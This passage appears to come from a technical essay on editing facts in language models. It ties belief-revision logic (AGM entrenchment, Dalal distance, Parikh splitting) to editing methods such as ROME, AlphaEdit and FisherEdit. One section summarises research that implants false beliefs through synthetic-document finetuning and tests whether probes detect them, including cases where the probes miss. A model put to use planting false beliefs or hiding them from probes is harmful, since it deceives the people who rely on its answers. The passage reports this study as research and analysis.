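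The evaluator must also check that a failed edit is a refusal. Under Relative Success, an agent that rejects a claim keeps all its old beliefs. If the model still places the tower in Paris but now says it is in Italy, the edit has damaged its beliefs. If its old beliefs are all intact, the evaluator can repeat the claim and give the model a report of the move that it can check. If the model still answers "Paris", it has failed to accept a correction.

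## Deciding which background beliefs give way

Suppose the editor wants the model to accept that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The model must then give up "the tower is in Paris". It must also give up at least one of the beliefs "the tower is in France", "Rome is in Italy" and "whatever is in a city is in that city's country", but logic doesn't determine which.

Most people have a strong intuition about the tower case, but Almeida and Casals give an example where intuition helps less. We believe that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. Then we learn that Massaguassú is in Brazil. If compatriots are people born in the same country, one of our three old beliefs is false, and we can't tell which from the sentences alone.

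### Remainders and selection functions

AGM contraction starts from the largest subsets of K that don't imply p. These are the remainders of K with respect to p, and K ⊥ p is the set of all of them. Adding any other belief from K to a remainder would make it imply p. To make room for "the tower is in Rome", we need the remainders of K with respect to "the tower is not in Rome".

If the model has only the four beliefs above, we can write the remainders out. None of them contains "the tower is in Paris".

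| Remainder | What follows once we add "the tower is in Rome" |
|---|---|
| "Rome is in Italy" and the rule | The tower is in Italy |
| "The tower is in France" and the rule | Rome is in France |
| "The tower is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" | The tower is an exception to the rule |

With γ for the selection function that picks the best of them, contraction is

K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

This is partial meet contraction, where "meet" means intersection. If γ picks only the top row, the edited model places the tower in Italy. If γ ranks the top two rows as equally good, the model keeps the rule and loses the other two beliefs. A closed belief set would also keep "the tower is in France or Rome is in Italy", because that follows from both remainders. The model would then believe that the tower and Rome are in the same country, either France or Italy.

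If γ always picks a single remainder, the model gives up as little as possible, but with closed belief sets it ends up with a belief about every question. Suppose the model has no belief about whether the tower is open on Mondays. It believes that the tower is not in Rome, so its belief set contains both "if the tower is in Rome, it is open on Mondays" and "if the tower is in Rome, it is closed on Mondays", since a conditional is trivially true when its "if" part is false. A remainder can't contain both, because together they imply that the tower is not in Rome, but it must contain one of them. A remainder is as large as possible, so it leaves out the "open" sentence only if adding it would bring back "not in Rome", and in that case it already implies the "closed" sentence. So once we add that the tower is in Rome, the model believes either that it is open on Mondays or that it is closed,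 and the same argument applies to every other question.

Picking every remainder has the opposite effect, leaving the model with only the new fact and its consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the properties of both extremes highly unrealistic, so a sensible γ has to pick only some remainders. If it picks the best ones according to a single transitive preference, the resulting revision satisfies all eight AGM postulates.

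### The five conditions on entrenchment

Nobody can rank the remainders of a large belief set one by one. Gärdenfors and Makinson showed in 1988 that it is enough to rank sentences by entrenchment. Write p ≤ q if p is at most as entrenched as q, and p < q if it is less entrenched. The ranking has to meet five conditions:

| Condition | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r | The comparisons have to fit into one ranking |
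| Dominance | If p implies q, then p ≤ q | An agent that gives up q has to give up p as well |
| Conjunctiveness | p ≤ (p & q) or q ≤ (p & q) | To give up "p and q", an agent only has to give up one of them |
| Minimality | If K is consistent, p is outside K exactly when p ≤ q for every q | Sentences that the agent doesn't believe come last |
| Maximality | If q ≤ p for every q, then p is a logical truth | Only logical truths are impossible to give up |

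Dominance and Conjunctiveness together make "p and q" exactly as entrenched as the weaker of the two.

An agent that gives up p, where p is not a logical truth, keeps another belief q exactly when p < (p ∨ q), with ∨ for "or". We can turn this into a rule for revision with the Levi identity. Write p → q for "if p, then q", understood as true whenever p is false. After revising by p, the agent believes q exactly when p → q survives the removal of ¬p. By the rule for contraction, that happens when ¬p < (p → q). And ¬p is equivalent to the conjunction of p → q and p → ¬q, so it is as entrenched as the weaker of them. For any p that is not a contradiction, the rule therefore becomes

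q ∈ K ∗ p exactly when (p → ¬q) < (p → q)

On this account, the edited model should still believe that the tower was built for the 1889 Paris fair exactly when "if the tower is in Rome, it was built for the fair" is more entrenched than "if the tower is in Rome, it was not". If the two are equally entrenched, the model should have no opinion.

### A worked ordering

Nobody can rank infinitely many sentences by hand, but we can rank the listed beliefs and derive the rest. We give each listed belief a number, with higher numbers for beliefs that are harder to give up. We then rank every other sentence by the strongest argument for it, where an argument is as strong as its weakest premise. This method satisfies all five conditions.

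Suppose the rule about cities and countries has rank 4, "Rome is in Italy" rank 3, "the tower is in France" rank 2, and "the tower is in Paris" rank 1. The conditional "if the tower is in Rome, it is in Italy" follows from the rule and "Rome is in Italy", so it has rank 3. The best argument for "if the tower is in Rome, it is not in Italy" relies on the tower being in France, so that conditional has rank 2. The first conditional ranks higher, so the edited model should place the tower in Italy.

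If we leave "the tower is in Paris" at the bottom and reorder the other three, we get different answers:

| Order, most entrenched first | What gives way | The tower's country |
|---|---|---|
| Rule; Rome in Italy; tower in France | "The tower is in France" | Italy |
| Rule; tower in France; Rome in Italy | "Rome is in Italy" | France, because Rome is in France |
| Rome in Italy; tower in France; rule | The rule | France, as an exception |
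| Rule; then the other two tied | Both of the tied beliefs | Rome's country, whichever that is |

Each of these is a correct AGM revision, and even the unusual orders are sometimes reasonable. From 1809 to 1814, Rome belonged to Napoleon's French Empire. If a model answering questions about 1811 believes that a general is in France and then learns that he is in Rome, it should give up "Rome is in Italy". The rule also has exceptions. People often say that St Peter's Basilica is in Rome, but it stands in Vatican City, a separate country.

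The ordering also affects beliefs that have nothing to do with the conflict. Suppose the model believes, with rank 1, that the tower is 330 metres tall. "The tower is not in Rome" has rank 2, and it implies both "if the tower is in Rome, it is 330 metres tall" and "if the tower is in Rome, it is not 330 metres tall". Both therefore have rank 2, so the model loses its belief about the height when it is edited to place the tower in Rome. An editor who wants good locality has to rank such beliefs above the belief that the edit contradicts, or rank the "if" sentences directly.

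### Where an ordering for a language model could come from

Gärdenfors wanted entrenchment to reflect how much a belief explains. An agent that must choose between a law of nature and a single fact should generally keep the law. On this view, the rule about cities and countries is the most entrenched, because we use it for every building in every city. "Rome is in Italy" supports many beliefs about Rome's buildings and residents, while "the tower is in France" supports few. This ranking gives the intuitive answer for the tower, but not for John and Pedro, because all three beliefs about them are single facts.

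Entrenchment could also be based on the model's own probabilities. REFLEX, which builds a graph of beliefs outside the model, already uses confidence this way to choose which labels to change. But probabilities don't satisfy the conditions on entrenchment. If a model has credence 0.9 in each of two independent claims, its credence in both together should be 0.81, which is lower than either and so violates conjunctiveness. An editor can avoid this problem by using probabilities only to rank the listed beliefs. However, a model may well be almost certain of all three beliefs about the tower, and the ranking would then depend on tiny differences that could change with the wording of the question.

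Frequency in the training data, which is easier to count when the data is public, would probably give a different answer. Many texts mention that the Eiffel Tower is in France or that Rome is in Italy, but hardly anyone writes down the rule that whatever is in a city is in that city's country. A simple count would rank the rule last, so the edited model should treat the tower as an exception and leave it in France.

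The editor can also choose an ordering. This is the only source that can take the purpose of the edit into account, as in the case of Rome in 1811. But two editors with different orderings can request the same edit and disagree about whether it worked.

### Frequency and resistance to edits

How often a fact appeared in training seems to affect how easily a model accepts a new answer. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained a family of small models on English Wikipedia and labeled the people, places and things each passage mentions, including by pronoun or nickname. They could then count how often the two halves of a fact had appeared together in training.

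They then tested in-context edits on a model with 1 billion parameters, using questions that it had answered correctly at some stage of training. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of France is Rome and had the model complete "The capital of France is". The edit succeeded if the model output "Rome". Edits worked best when the subject and its original answer had appeared together in only 1 to 10 training steps, rather than 100 or more.

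Gottesman and colleagues found that edits are harder when the subject and the *new* answer have often appeared together. One possible reason is that the model has already learned some other relation between the two.

Resistance to editing also grew during training. At the earliest checkpoint, 58% to 78% of edits succeeded. After about one pass through the data, strongly associated facts became resistant to editing. The success rate for weakly associated facts fell, partly recovered and then fell again. Facts were also easier to edit if the model had switched between right and wrong answers on them during training.

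*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) also links stability to familiarity. But the LMEnt results are about whether a model gives the requested answer, not which background belief it drops afterwards. They are also correlations, and facts that come up often may differ from rare ones in other ways. So they suggest that "the tower is in Paris" will be hard to replace, but they don't show whether "the tower is in France" or "Rome is in Italy" will give way.

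### Plausibility and the depth of an edit

Slocum and colleagues looked at a different kind of resistance, which depends on how plausible the new claim is to the model. They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, using detailed descriptions of a world where each claim is true. They compared three methods:

- **Prompting:** another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and they used the most effective one.
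- **AlphaEdit:** this descendant of ROME changes the weights in one layer, while restricting the change so that it has little effect on other facts.
- **Synthetic document finetuning:** they trained the model on 40,000 documents that support the claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

To see whether the model used a claim, the researchers gave it practical tasks, asked about the claim's consequences, and had it roughly estimate related quantities. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should expect a bakery to spend more on maintaining its ovens. To test how robust the belief was, they told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to criticize a text supporting the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

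Prompted models used the claims but often abandoned them under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly everything, often implanting one aspect of a claim without connecting it to the rest. Models finetuned on documents used the claims and defended them, except for many of the most absurd ones. Slocum and colleagues also had a finetuned reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for longer about six of the claims. The extra reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its position while reasoning at most 10% of the time.

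They also looked for differences inside the model. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states, in this case to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true, apart from the most absurd. Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder by implanting 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and training probes to detect the false ones. The results for document finetuning depended on plausibility:

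| Plausibility level | Number of claims in the main tests | Example | Could the harder probes detect the claims? | Did a warning in the documents weaken belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes | Yes |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air | Yes | Little or not at all |
| Before the training cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | They missed 3 of 5 | Little or not at all |
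| After the training cutoff | 5 | Assad's forces crushed the uprising of December 2024 | They missed all of them | Little or not at all |

The generated documents use more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does. The probes may have partly relied on this difference, so their results don't prove that the model privately rejects the claims they can detect.

The warnings in the last column stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make the model believe something false. When asked, models could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still implanted the more plausible claims. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to *pretend* that the claim was true, the model went back to its old answer once the instruction was gone. It had practised giving the same false answers without coming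 to believe them, which supports the distinction between supposition and belief.

Less plausible claims also needed more training. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, the model firmly gave the new answer to direct questions about subtle claims and events before the cutoff, while belief in egregious claims kept growing after that. The variety of the documents mattered too. One egregious claim was that programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that makes reviewers skip code. Belief in it was 80% when the model trained on 40,000 different documents, but 50% when it trained for the same amount on 2,000 repeated ones.

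Slocum and colleagues also tried to predict which edits would succeed. The original model's log-probability for the false answer was a good predictor, explaining about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures (r² near 0.6). Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 worked much less well. Token probabilities are therefore a better guide than the model's own ratings to how strongly it will resist an edit.

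### Attempts to repeat the findings

Sutradhar and Roger came closest to a replication, using the same four levels but writing new claims. They finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents for each of 25 claims, to compare with their own method of putting claims in a tag. They also report that most egregious claims are hard to implant. But their tag method did poorly on events after the training cutoff as well, even though the model had no earlier belief about them to overcome. Some kinds of edit can therefore fail even when resistance is low.

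*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a smaller follow-up published as a blog post, seems to contradict the link with plausibility. It describes finetuning two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on three egregiously false claims. The author used a probe to estimate each model's credence in 20 statements related to each claim, and in their negations. Credences near 0 or 1 shifted more than those in the middle, so the author concluded that extreme confidence doesn't make a belief stable.

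The two results are compatible, because a large shift can still leave a low credence. In the 8-billion-parameter model, credence in the false baking instructions rose by 0.38, from 0.09 to 0.47, while credence in a newly discovered dwarf planet rose by only 0.09, from 0.85 to 0.94. The starting value also limits how far a credence can rise or fall.

In the same experiment, the results were less encouraging for statements that the baking claim should have made more likely. Credence in them rose by 0.27 in the smaller model but fell by 0.02 in the larger one. Training on false claims also made the probe worse at separating obvious truths from obvious falsehoods, so some of the shifts may reflect general damage rather than belief revision.

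### What is hard to change and what should be kept

These experiments measure how strongly a model resists a change, but an editor needs to know which beliefs the model *ought* to keep. The beliefs that are hardest to change are often the ones worth keeping. For example, we would consider a model right to resist the claim that arithmetic varies from place to place. But if a popular myth appears thousands of times in the training data and its correction appears twice, the myth may be more entrenched by every measure of resistance, and an editor who relied on those measures would protect the myth.

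*Martingale Score* (2025) uses "belief entrenchment" to name a fault, the tendency to update in favour of what one already thinks instead of in response to evidence. It reports that this is common across models and prompting methods. Entrenchment in the AGM sense isn't a fault, because every agent needs some way to choose between its old beliefs, but it is a mistake to treat a belief's resistance to change as a reason to keep it.

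Inferring the ordering from the edited model's own answers would be even worse. If the model's answers put the tower in Rome and Rome in France, we can suppose that "Rome is in Italy" was its least entrenched belief. For any consistent set of answers that includes the new fact and everything that follows from the answers, some ordering will justify it, so no such set could count as a mistake.

The editor should therefore choose a defensible ordering of beliefs before making the edit. Ranking beliefs by explanatory role is a good default, with exceptions for cases like Rome in 1811. Measuring how strongly beliefs resist change is still useful for planning the edit. If "the tower is in France" is likely to survive an edit to the tower's city, the editor can target that belief directly or train on more documents that place the tower in Italy.

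Sometimes there is no good reason to prefer one ordering. In the case of John and Pedro, a tester without further evidence should accept an answer that gives up any one of the three beliefs, or one that suspends judgement about which is false. If the tester marked only one of these answers as correct, the test would measure whether the model shares the tester's arbitrary choice.

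## Choosing the measure by which a change is minimal

Instead of ranking beliefs, an editor might accept the new fact in whichever way changes the least. This requires a measure of change, but the obvious measures depend on how we describe the beliefs. The same problem arises when we measure changes to a model's weights.

### Counting changed atoms

Mukesh Dalal proposed one measure in 1988. An atom is a basic sentence that the language doesn't build out of others, and a world makes each atom true or false. The distance between two worlds is the number of atoms on which they differ. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, defines the distance from a belief set K to a world w as the distance from w to the nearest world where all of K is true:

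D(K, w) = min { distance(v, w) : v ∈ [K] }

To revise by a new sentence, the agent keeps the worlds with the smallest D among those where the sentence is true. This method satisfies all eight AGM postulates.

*Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (Haldimann and Beierle, 2022) gives the example of two programs running on one computer. Let p be "the first program has internet access" and q be "the second program has internet access". Suppose an agent believes both, then learns that they are not both true.

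We could also describe the same situations with p and a new atom r, "p and q have the same truth value". This loses no information, because q is true exactly when p and r have the same truth value. But it changes the distances:

| World | Changes, counting p and q | Changes, counting p and r |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first program has access | 1 (q) | 1 (r) |
| Only the second program has access | 1 (p) | 2 (p and r) |
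| Neither program has access | 2 (p and q) | 1 (p) |

If we use p and q, the agent concludes that exactly one program has lost access. If we use p and r, it concludes that the second program has lost access and has no opinion about the first. If we use q and r, it concludes that the first program has lost access and has no opinion about the second.

Most of us would probably guess instead that the computer has lost its connection. That is the likeliest explanation because, as Haldimann and Beierle say, usually both programs have access or neither does. No pair of atoms can single out the world where neither has access, because with two atoms there are always two worlds one change away.

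The problem is that Dalal's method can give a different result after we translate its symbols. Haldimann and Beierle show that it lacks language independence, which Marquis and Schwind define in *Lost in Translation* as giving the same result after such a translation. This property is stronger than invariance under renaming of atoms, which *Surprise Minimization Revision Operators* (2021) lists among the postulates that characterize Dalal's method. The wording of the new sentence doesn't cause the problem either, since the method gives the same result for any two logically equivalent sentences.

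A more sophisticated way of counting changes wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose the result may depend only on the old belief set and the new sentence, and must stay the same however we redescribe the worlds. In the example, we can redescribe the worlds so that any two of the three in the table swap places, while the belief set and the new sentence stay the same. The result must therefore keep all three worlds or none, and keeping none would make it inconsistent, so it must keep all three. The agent then believes only that the programs don't both have access, which makes it the forgetful agent that the AGM postulates allow. To retain more of its old beliefs, an agent needs something besides its belief set and the new sentence.

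### Where the extra structure could come from

One reply is that some vocabularies are better than others. Philosophers have argued about this when discussing truthlikeness, the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the subject gives an example in which the weather is hot, rainy and windy. The theory "not hot, but rainy and windy" makes one mistake, and "not hot, not rainy and not windy" makes three.

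We can also call the weather "minnesotan" if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, and "arizonan" if it is hot exactly when it is windy. The true description becomes "hot, minnesotan and arizonan". In these terms, the theory that had one mistake has three, and the theory that had three has one. We can't reject the new words for being defined in terms of the old ones, since "rainy" can likewise be defined as "hot exactly when it is minnesotan".

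A realist can answer that "hot" and "rainy" pick out real features of the world and "minnesotan" doesn't. But then we need to know which features are real. Titelbaum (2010) proves in *Not Enough There There* that if evidence ever favours one hypothesis over another without entailing or refuting either, some properties must count as special before the evidence comes in. We would need evidence to discover which properties are special, but we couldn't interpret that evidence without already having a list of them.

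Another answer is that the two vocabularies don't express the same possibilities, because a possibility's identity depends partly on which others are next to it. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that two testers with different vocabularies could no longer disagree about an edit, because they would be talking about different things.

More modestly, an editor can choose a vocabulary to suit a purpose. Someone who repairs firewalls, for example, has good reason to use r as an atom. The choice is then part of the edit request, and another editor can reasonably choose differently.

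Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, starts from topics instead. A belief set T splits between two languages, L₁ and L₂, with no atoms in common, if T = Cn(A, B) for some A in L₁ and some B in L₂. Parikh proves that every belief set has a single finest splitting. His Axiom P says that if the new sentence C belongs to L₁, the agent should revise only that part:

T ∗ C = (Cn(A) ∗ C) + B

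For example, if you believe only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and then find that Susan isn't beautiful, you should still believe that Barbara is rich. It would be different if you believed that Barbara made her money representing Susan, a beautiful model. Axiom P excludes the forgetful agent, and it is close to what people want from locality.

However, the topics depend on the choice of atoms. The Eiffel Tower has a restaurant, Le Jules Verne. Let p now be "the tower is in Paris", q "the restaurant is in Paris", and r again "p and q have the same truth value". A model believes all three and learns that the tower is no longer in Paris. If p and q are the atoms, they are separate topics, so Axiom P requires the model to keep believing that the restaurant is in Paris. If p and r are the atoms, Axiom P requires the model to keep believing r, which now implies that the restaurant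 is not in Paris either.

Parikh accepts this and gives a similar case. If his children Vikram and Uma have gone to a movie together, he may treat "they are together" as an atom. When he finds that Uma is home, he concludes that Vikram is home too. Haldimann and Beierle suggest extending Axiom P to topics that appear only after a redescription, but in the restaurant case the extended axiom would require both answers, which contradict each other. The choice of vocabulary also arises in editing datasets. Listing the restaurant's location as "Paris" resembles using the first vocabulary, and listing it as "Eiffel Tower" resembles using the second.

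Axiom P also doesn't determine which beliefs to drop when the new sentence connects two topics. In Parikh's example, a person believes that the country of Saturnia is hot and Urania is cold, and then learns that their climates are very similar. Parikh's simplest procedure drops every belief about the affected topics.

Parikh points out that this procedure conflicts with Superexpansion. Suppose a model believes that the tower is open on Mondays and isn't in Rome. If it learns that the tower is in Rome, it keeps its belief about Mondays. If it instead learns "the tower is closed on Mondays or in Rome", it drops both beliefs because both topics are affected. Adding "the tower is open on Mondays or in Rome" then implies that the tower is in Rome but doesn't restore the belief about Mondays, even though the two claims together are equivalent to "the tower is in Rome".

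We can avoid atoms by ordering the worlds directly, as Grove did with his circles. Haldimann and Beierle prove that two standard methods of this kind, natural and lexicographic revision, are language independent, because both methods use only each world's position in the ordering and whether the new sentence is true there. If the agent ranks "neither program has access" just after "both have access", it gets the intuitive answer whatever we choose as atoms.

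Someone still has to choose the ordering. In *Distance Semantics for Belief Revision*, Lehmann, Magidor and Schlechta (1999) start from any distance between worlds, even one that differs by direction, and say they don't aim to propose a particular one. Nobody can write out the ordering for a real model either, since just 20 atomic propositions give more than a million worlds.

| Source of structure | Answer when the programs don't both have access | What it assumes |
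|---|---|---|
| Privileged atoms p and q | Exactly one has lost access | That this vocabulary is the right one |
| Parikh's topics | Open, because the sentence connects both topics | That the atoms are given, and that separate topics don't affect each other |
| An ordering of worlds | Neither has access, if that world comes next | That somebody can supply the ordering |

### The ROME update as a smallest change

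Weight-editing methods also minimize change, but they measure it in numbers instead of sentences. ROME edits a lookup table W that maps subject keys to values. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (2024) states the edit as a constrained least-squares problem, which we can solve in a few lines.

Let the columns of a matrix S be the keys of stored facts, and the columns of V their values. We want a new matrix Ŵ = W + Δ that returns v∗ for the edit key k∗ and otherwise makes ‖ŴS − V‖² as small as possible. Assume that W is already the best fit. The error of Ŵ is then the error of W plus ‖ΔS‖², so we only need to minimise

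‖ΔS‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ), where C = SSᵀ

In practice, C comes from a sample of Wikipedia text. Write e = v∗ − Wk∗ for the change that the edit must make, so that the constraint is Δk∗ = e. With a vector λ of Lagrange multipliers, the solution must satisfy ΔC = λk∗ᵀ, and therefore Δ = λk∗ᵀC⁻¹. Putting this into the constraint gives λ = e / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗), so

Δ = e k∗ᵀC⁻¹ / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

This is the ROME formula from earlier, with Λ written out. It also tells us what happens to every other fact. The output for a fact with key k moves by Δk, which is the edit e multiplied by

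s(k) = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

Suppose keys have only two components and the edit key is (1, 1). If C is the identity matrix, a fact with key (1, 0) moves by 1/2 of the edit. If C = diag(4, 1), then C⁻¹ = diag(1/4, 1), and the same fact moves by only (1/4) / (5/4) = 1/5 of the edit. The 4 means that stored keys tend to be larger in magnitude along the first direction, so the measure gives more weight to changes there.

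The fact with key (0, 1) moves by 1/2 in the first case and 4/5 in the second. The two keys add up to the edit key and the update is linear, so the two movements always add up to one whole edit. Changing C only changes how the edit is divided between them. ROME's measure limits change most along the directions that ordinary text uses most, so facts about rarely mentioned subjects may move more, regardless of which facts ought to move.

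*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured s(k) for the same fact in different languages, where it should ideally be close to 1. For English edits to Llama-3.1-8B, s(k) peaked at about 0.4 for German and stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu. After edits with AlphaEdit, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 97% of cases in English, 90% in German, 59% in Hindi and 54% in Urdu.

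The share doesn't explain everything, because ROME did better in German than in English on the same dataset. Verma and colleagues also found that the change a fact needs in another language mostly points in a different direction from the change the English edit makes. This is a bigger obstacle, because a larger share of the English change wouldn't be enough.

### AlphaEdit's null space

AlphaEdit uses a stricter measure. It finds the directions along which a sample of stored keys lies and projects them out of the edit, leaving only the null space. If P is the projection, then Pk = 0 for every protected key k, so the edit can't change the output for k. A simplified version for one edit replaces C⁻¹ with P in the ROME formula. If the protected keys all lie along (1, 0), the output for that key doesn't change, and the output for key (0, 1) changes by the full edit.

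This amounts to treating any change in a protected direction as infinitely large and giving changes in all other directions the same finite weight. If the edit key lies entirely in protected directions, no edit is possible. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) points out that AlphaEdit computes the null space once, from a fixed sample of preserved knowledge. The guarantee therefore covers only what that sample represents.

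*AlphaEdit* (2024) reports that adding the projection to other editing methods improved their editing scores by an average of 28% and the edited models' general abilities by 43%. But the projection may contribute little to AlphaEdit itself. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, found that at the default setting the projection is almost the identity matrix, because only a few dozen directions pass the threshold for protection. Removing it from AlphaEdit hardly changed the scores on Llama-3-8B, but changing the strength of a separate penalty on the size of the update changed them a great deal.

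Yang and colleagues also lowered the threshold so that the projection protected more directions. Locality improved, but efficacy and paraphrase generalization fell sharply because the protected directions also carried information needed for the edit. So in practice, AlphaEdit's measure is mostly the plain size of the weight change.

### Distance between weights and distance between outputs

The size of the weight change needed for an edit depends on which weights we use to represent the network's function, much as Dalal's count depends on the choice of atoms. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 1 and 1 compute the same function as weights of 10 and 0.1. To double the output, we have to move the first pair a distance of at least 0.59, but the second pair only about 0.1.

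An editor can avoid this by comparing what the model outputs before and after the edit. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for an old distribution P and a new distribution Q is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

Yang and colleagues measure the size of an edit as the average KL divergence between the model's old and new output distributions over a set of reference prompts. KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Two networks that compute the same function get the same value under this measure, even if their weights differ.

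The measured change depends on the reference prompts. Suppose that one edit lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.5 on prompts about the tower's restaurant, and another does the same on prompts about the Louvre. If each prompt has only two possible answers, the divergence on an affected prompt is about 0.37. When nine out of ten reference prompts are about the Louvre and the rest are about the restaurant, the average divergence is 0.037 for the first edit and 0.33 for the second. When nine out of ten are about the restaurant, these values are swapped. If the restaurant ought to move with the tower, prompts about it shouldn't be in the reference set, because the measure would count the correct ripple effect as damage.

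Calculating the divergence for every possible edit would be slow, so Yang and colleagues approximate it. For a small weight change u, the average divergence is roughly ½uᵀFu, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the outputs are to each weight and each pair of weights. Their method, FisherEdit, keeps only the diagonal of F, so changing a sensitive weight counts as a larger change. This still handles rescaled weights like 10 and 0.1, but it ignores how weights act together, so the measured size of an edit again depends partly on how we parameterize the network.

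FisherEdit estimates F from 1,000 exam questions in the MMLU benchmark, so weights that matter mainly for other subjects may get little protection. In a long series of edits to Llama-3-8B, FisherEdit scored 75.7 for locality and AlphaEdit 73.3, and both had efficacy above 99%.

### Jeffrey conditioning

KL divergence also connects minimal change to Bayesian reasoning. Ordinary conditioning makes the new sentence certain. Richard Jeffrey generalized it to cases where the sentence E only gets a new probability a. The agent scales the worlds where E is true so that they add up to a, scales the others so that they add up to 1 − a, and keeps the proportions within each group:

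Q(w) = a · P(w | E) + (1 − a) · P(w | ¬E)

Of all the distributions that give E the probability a, this one has the smallest KL divergence from P. To see why, write P_E and Q_E for the distributions within E, and split the divergence into parts:

D(Q‖P) = a log( a / P(E) ) + (1 − a) log( (1 − a) / P(¬E) ) + a · D(Q_E‖P_E) + (1 − a) · D(Q_¬E‖P_¬E)

The new probability a fixes the first two terms. The other two can't be negative, and both are zero when the proportions within each group stay the same. This gives Jeffrey's rule, which reduces to ordinary conditioning when a = 1. If a is strictly between 0 and 1, minimising D(P‖Q) gives the same answer.

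In the earlier example, the credences were 0.9990 that the tower is still in Paris, 0.0009 that it was always in Rome, and 0.0001 that somebody moved it there. If an edit raises the credence in "the tower is in Rome" to 0.9, Jeffrey's rule, which minimises KL divergence, changes these credences to 0.10, 0.81 and 0.09. The credence that the tower was built for the Paris fair falls from 0.9991 to 0.19. Minimising KL divergence therefore treats the edit as a correction, as ordinary conditioning does.

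This result is about one distribution over whole worlds, whereas FisherEdit's measure adds up the changes to separate distributions, one for each prompt. If an editor could change each prompt's answers independently, the smallest total change would alter only the edited prompt's answers, so there would be no ripple effects. With a distribution over worlds, changing the tower's city also changes its country, because in each world the tower's country is the one that contains its city. So minimizing KL divergence can produce either all of an edit's consequences or none, depending on which distributions the editor compares.

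### Overlap and side effects

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) tests how these measures work on real models, using edits that change several facts about one subject, such as Apple's chief executive and its headquarters. The edited models completed statements correctly but often failed when users asked for the same facts in a question or an instruction.

Rewording a prompt changes its key slightly, and the edit turns that difference into a change in the output. Liu and colleagues compared the size of this change with the largest random disturbance at which the model still gave the new answer over 90% of the time. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this tolerance averaged 92.9 for single edits but 23.3 when several facts shared a subject. With the usual C, rewording moved the output by 26.1 on average, which exceeds the tolerance for facts that share a subject. Replacing C with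 the identity matrix reduced the movement to 17.4, which is within that tolerance.

In the two-component example, suppose rewording a prompt shifts its key by (0, 0.1). The output then moves by 5% of the edit if C is the identity, but by 8% if C = diag(4, 1). C⁻¹ magnifies differences in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so a measure meant to protect other facts can make the edited fact more sensitive to rewording.

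Liu and colleagues argue that C isn't needed to protect other facts. The keys of different subjects are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04 in one comparison, so an edit to one subject should barely affect another. But an average near zero doesn't rule out a few subjects with similar keys, and an editor has most reason to worry about the facts about those subjects.

Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to identify which other facts an edit would disturb before making it. For each fact, their method, CLARE, takes the model's internal state at the end of the subject's name, in the last of the layers thought to matter most for recalling facts. The cosine similarity between two of these states predicts how much an edit to one fact will disturb the other.

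Baser and colleagues tested how closely overlap correlates with the shift in a model's outputs. They used five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3, with 1,000 pairs of an edited fact and an unedited one for each model. The rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92, compared with 0.39 to 0.69 for an older method that compares the gradients of the two facts. They chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which may make the correlations higher than they would be for random pairs.

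We would expect something like this from the ROME formula. If C is the identity and all keys have the same length, s(k) is exactly the cosine similarity between the two keys. CLARE uses a different internal state, but the idea is similar. An editor can use CLARE to find facts that an edit might affect but that no list of related subjects would include.

However, Baser and colleagues count every shift as a side effect, whether or not it should have happened. If the tower and its restaurant overlap, CLARE will predict that editing one disturbs the other, but not whether the restaurant will end up in Rome. An editor can use the overlap to decide which facts to check, but still has to work out the right answer for each.

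## Writing an edit request that settles its own consequences

Suppose a model learns from a reliable source that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, and someone then asks it for Obama's nationality. Both men could be American, Canadian, or from a third country. Hase and colleagues call this the problem of many possible worlds. A tester has little basis for deciding how probable the answer "American" should now be. David Lewis proposed picking the world most similar to ours, which works for many claims, but it is unclear which of these worlds is most similar.

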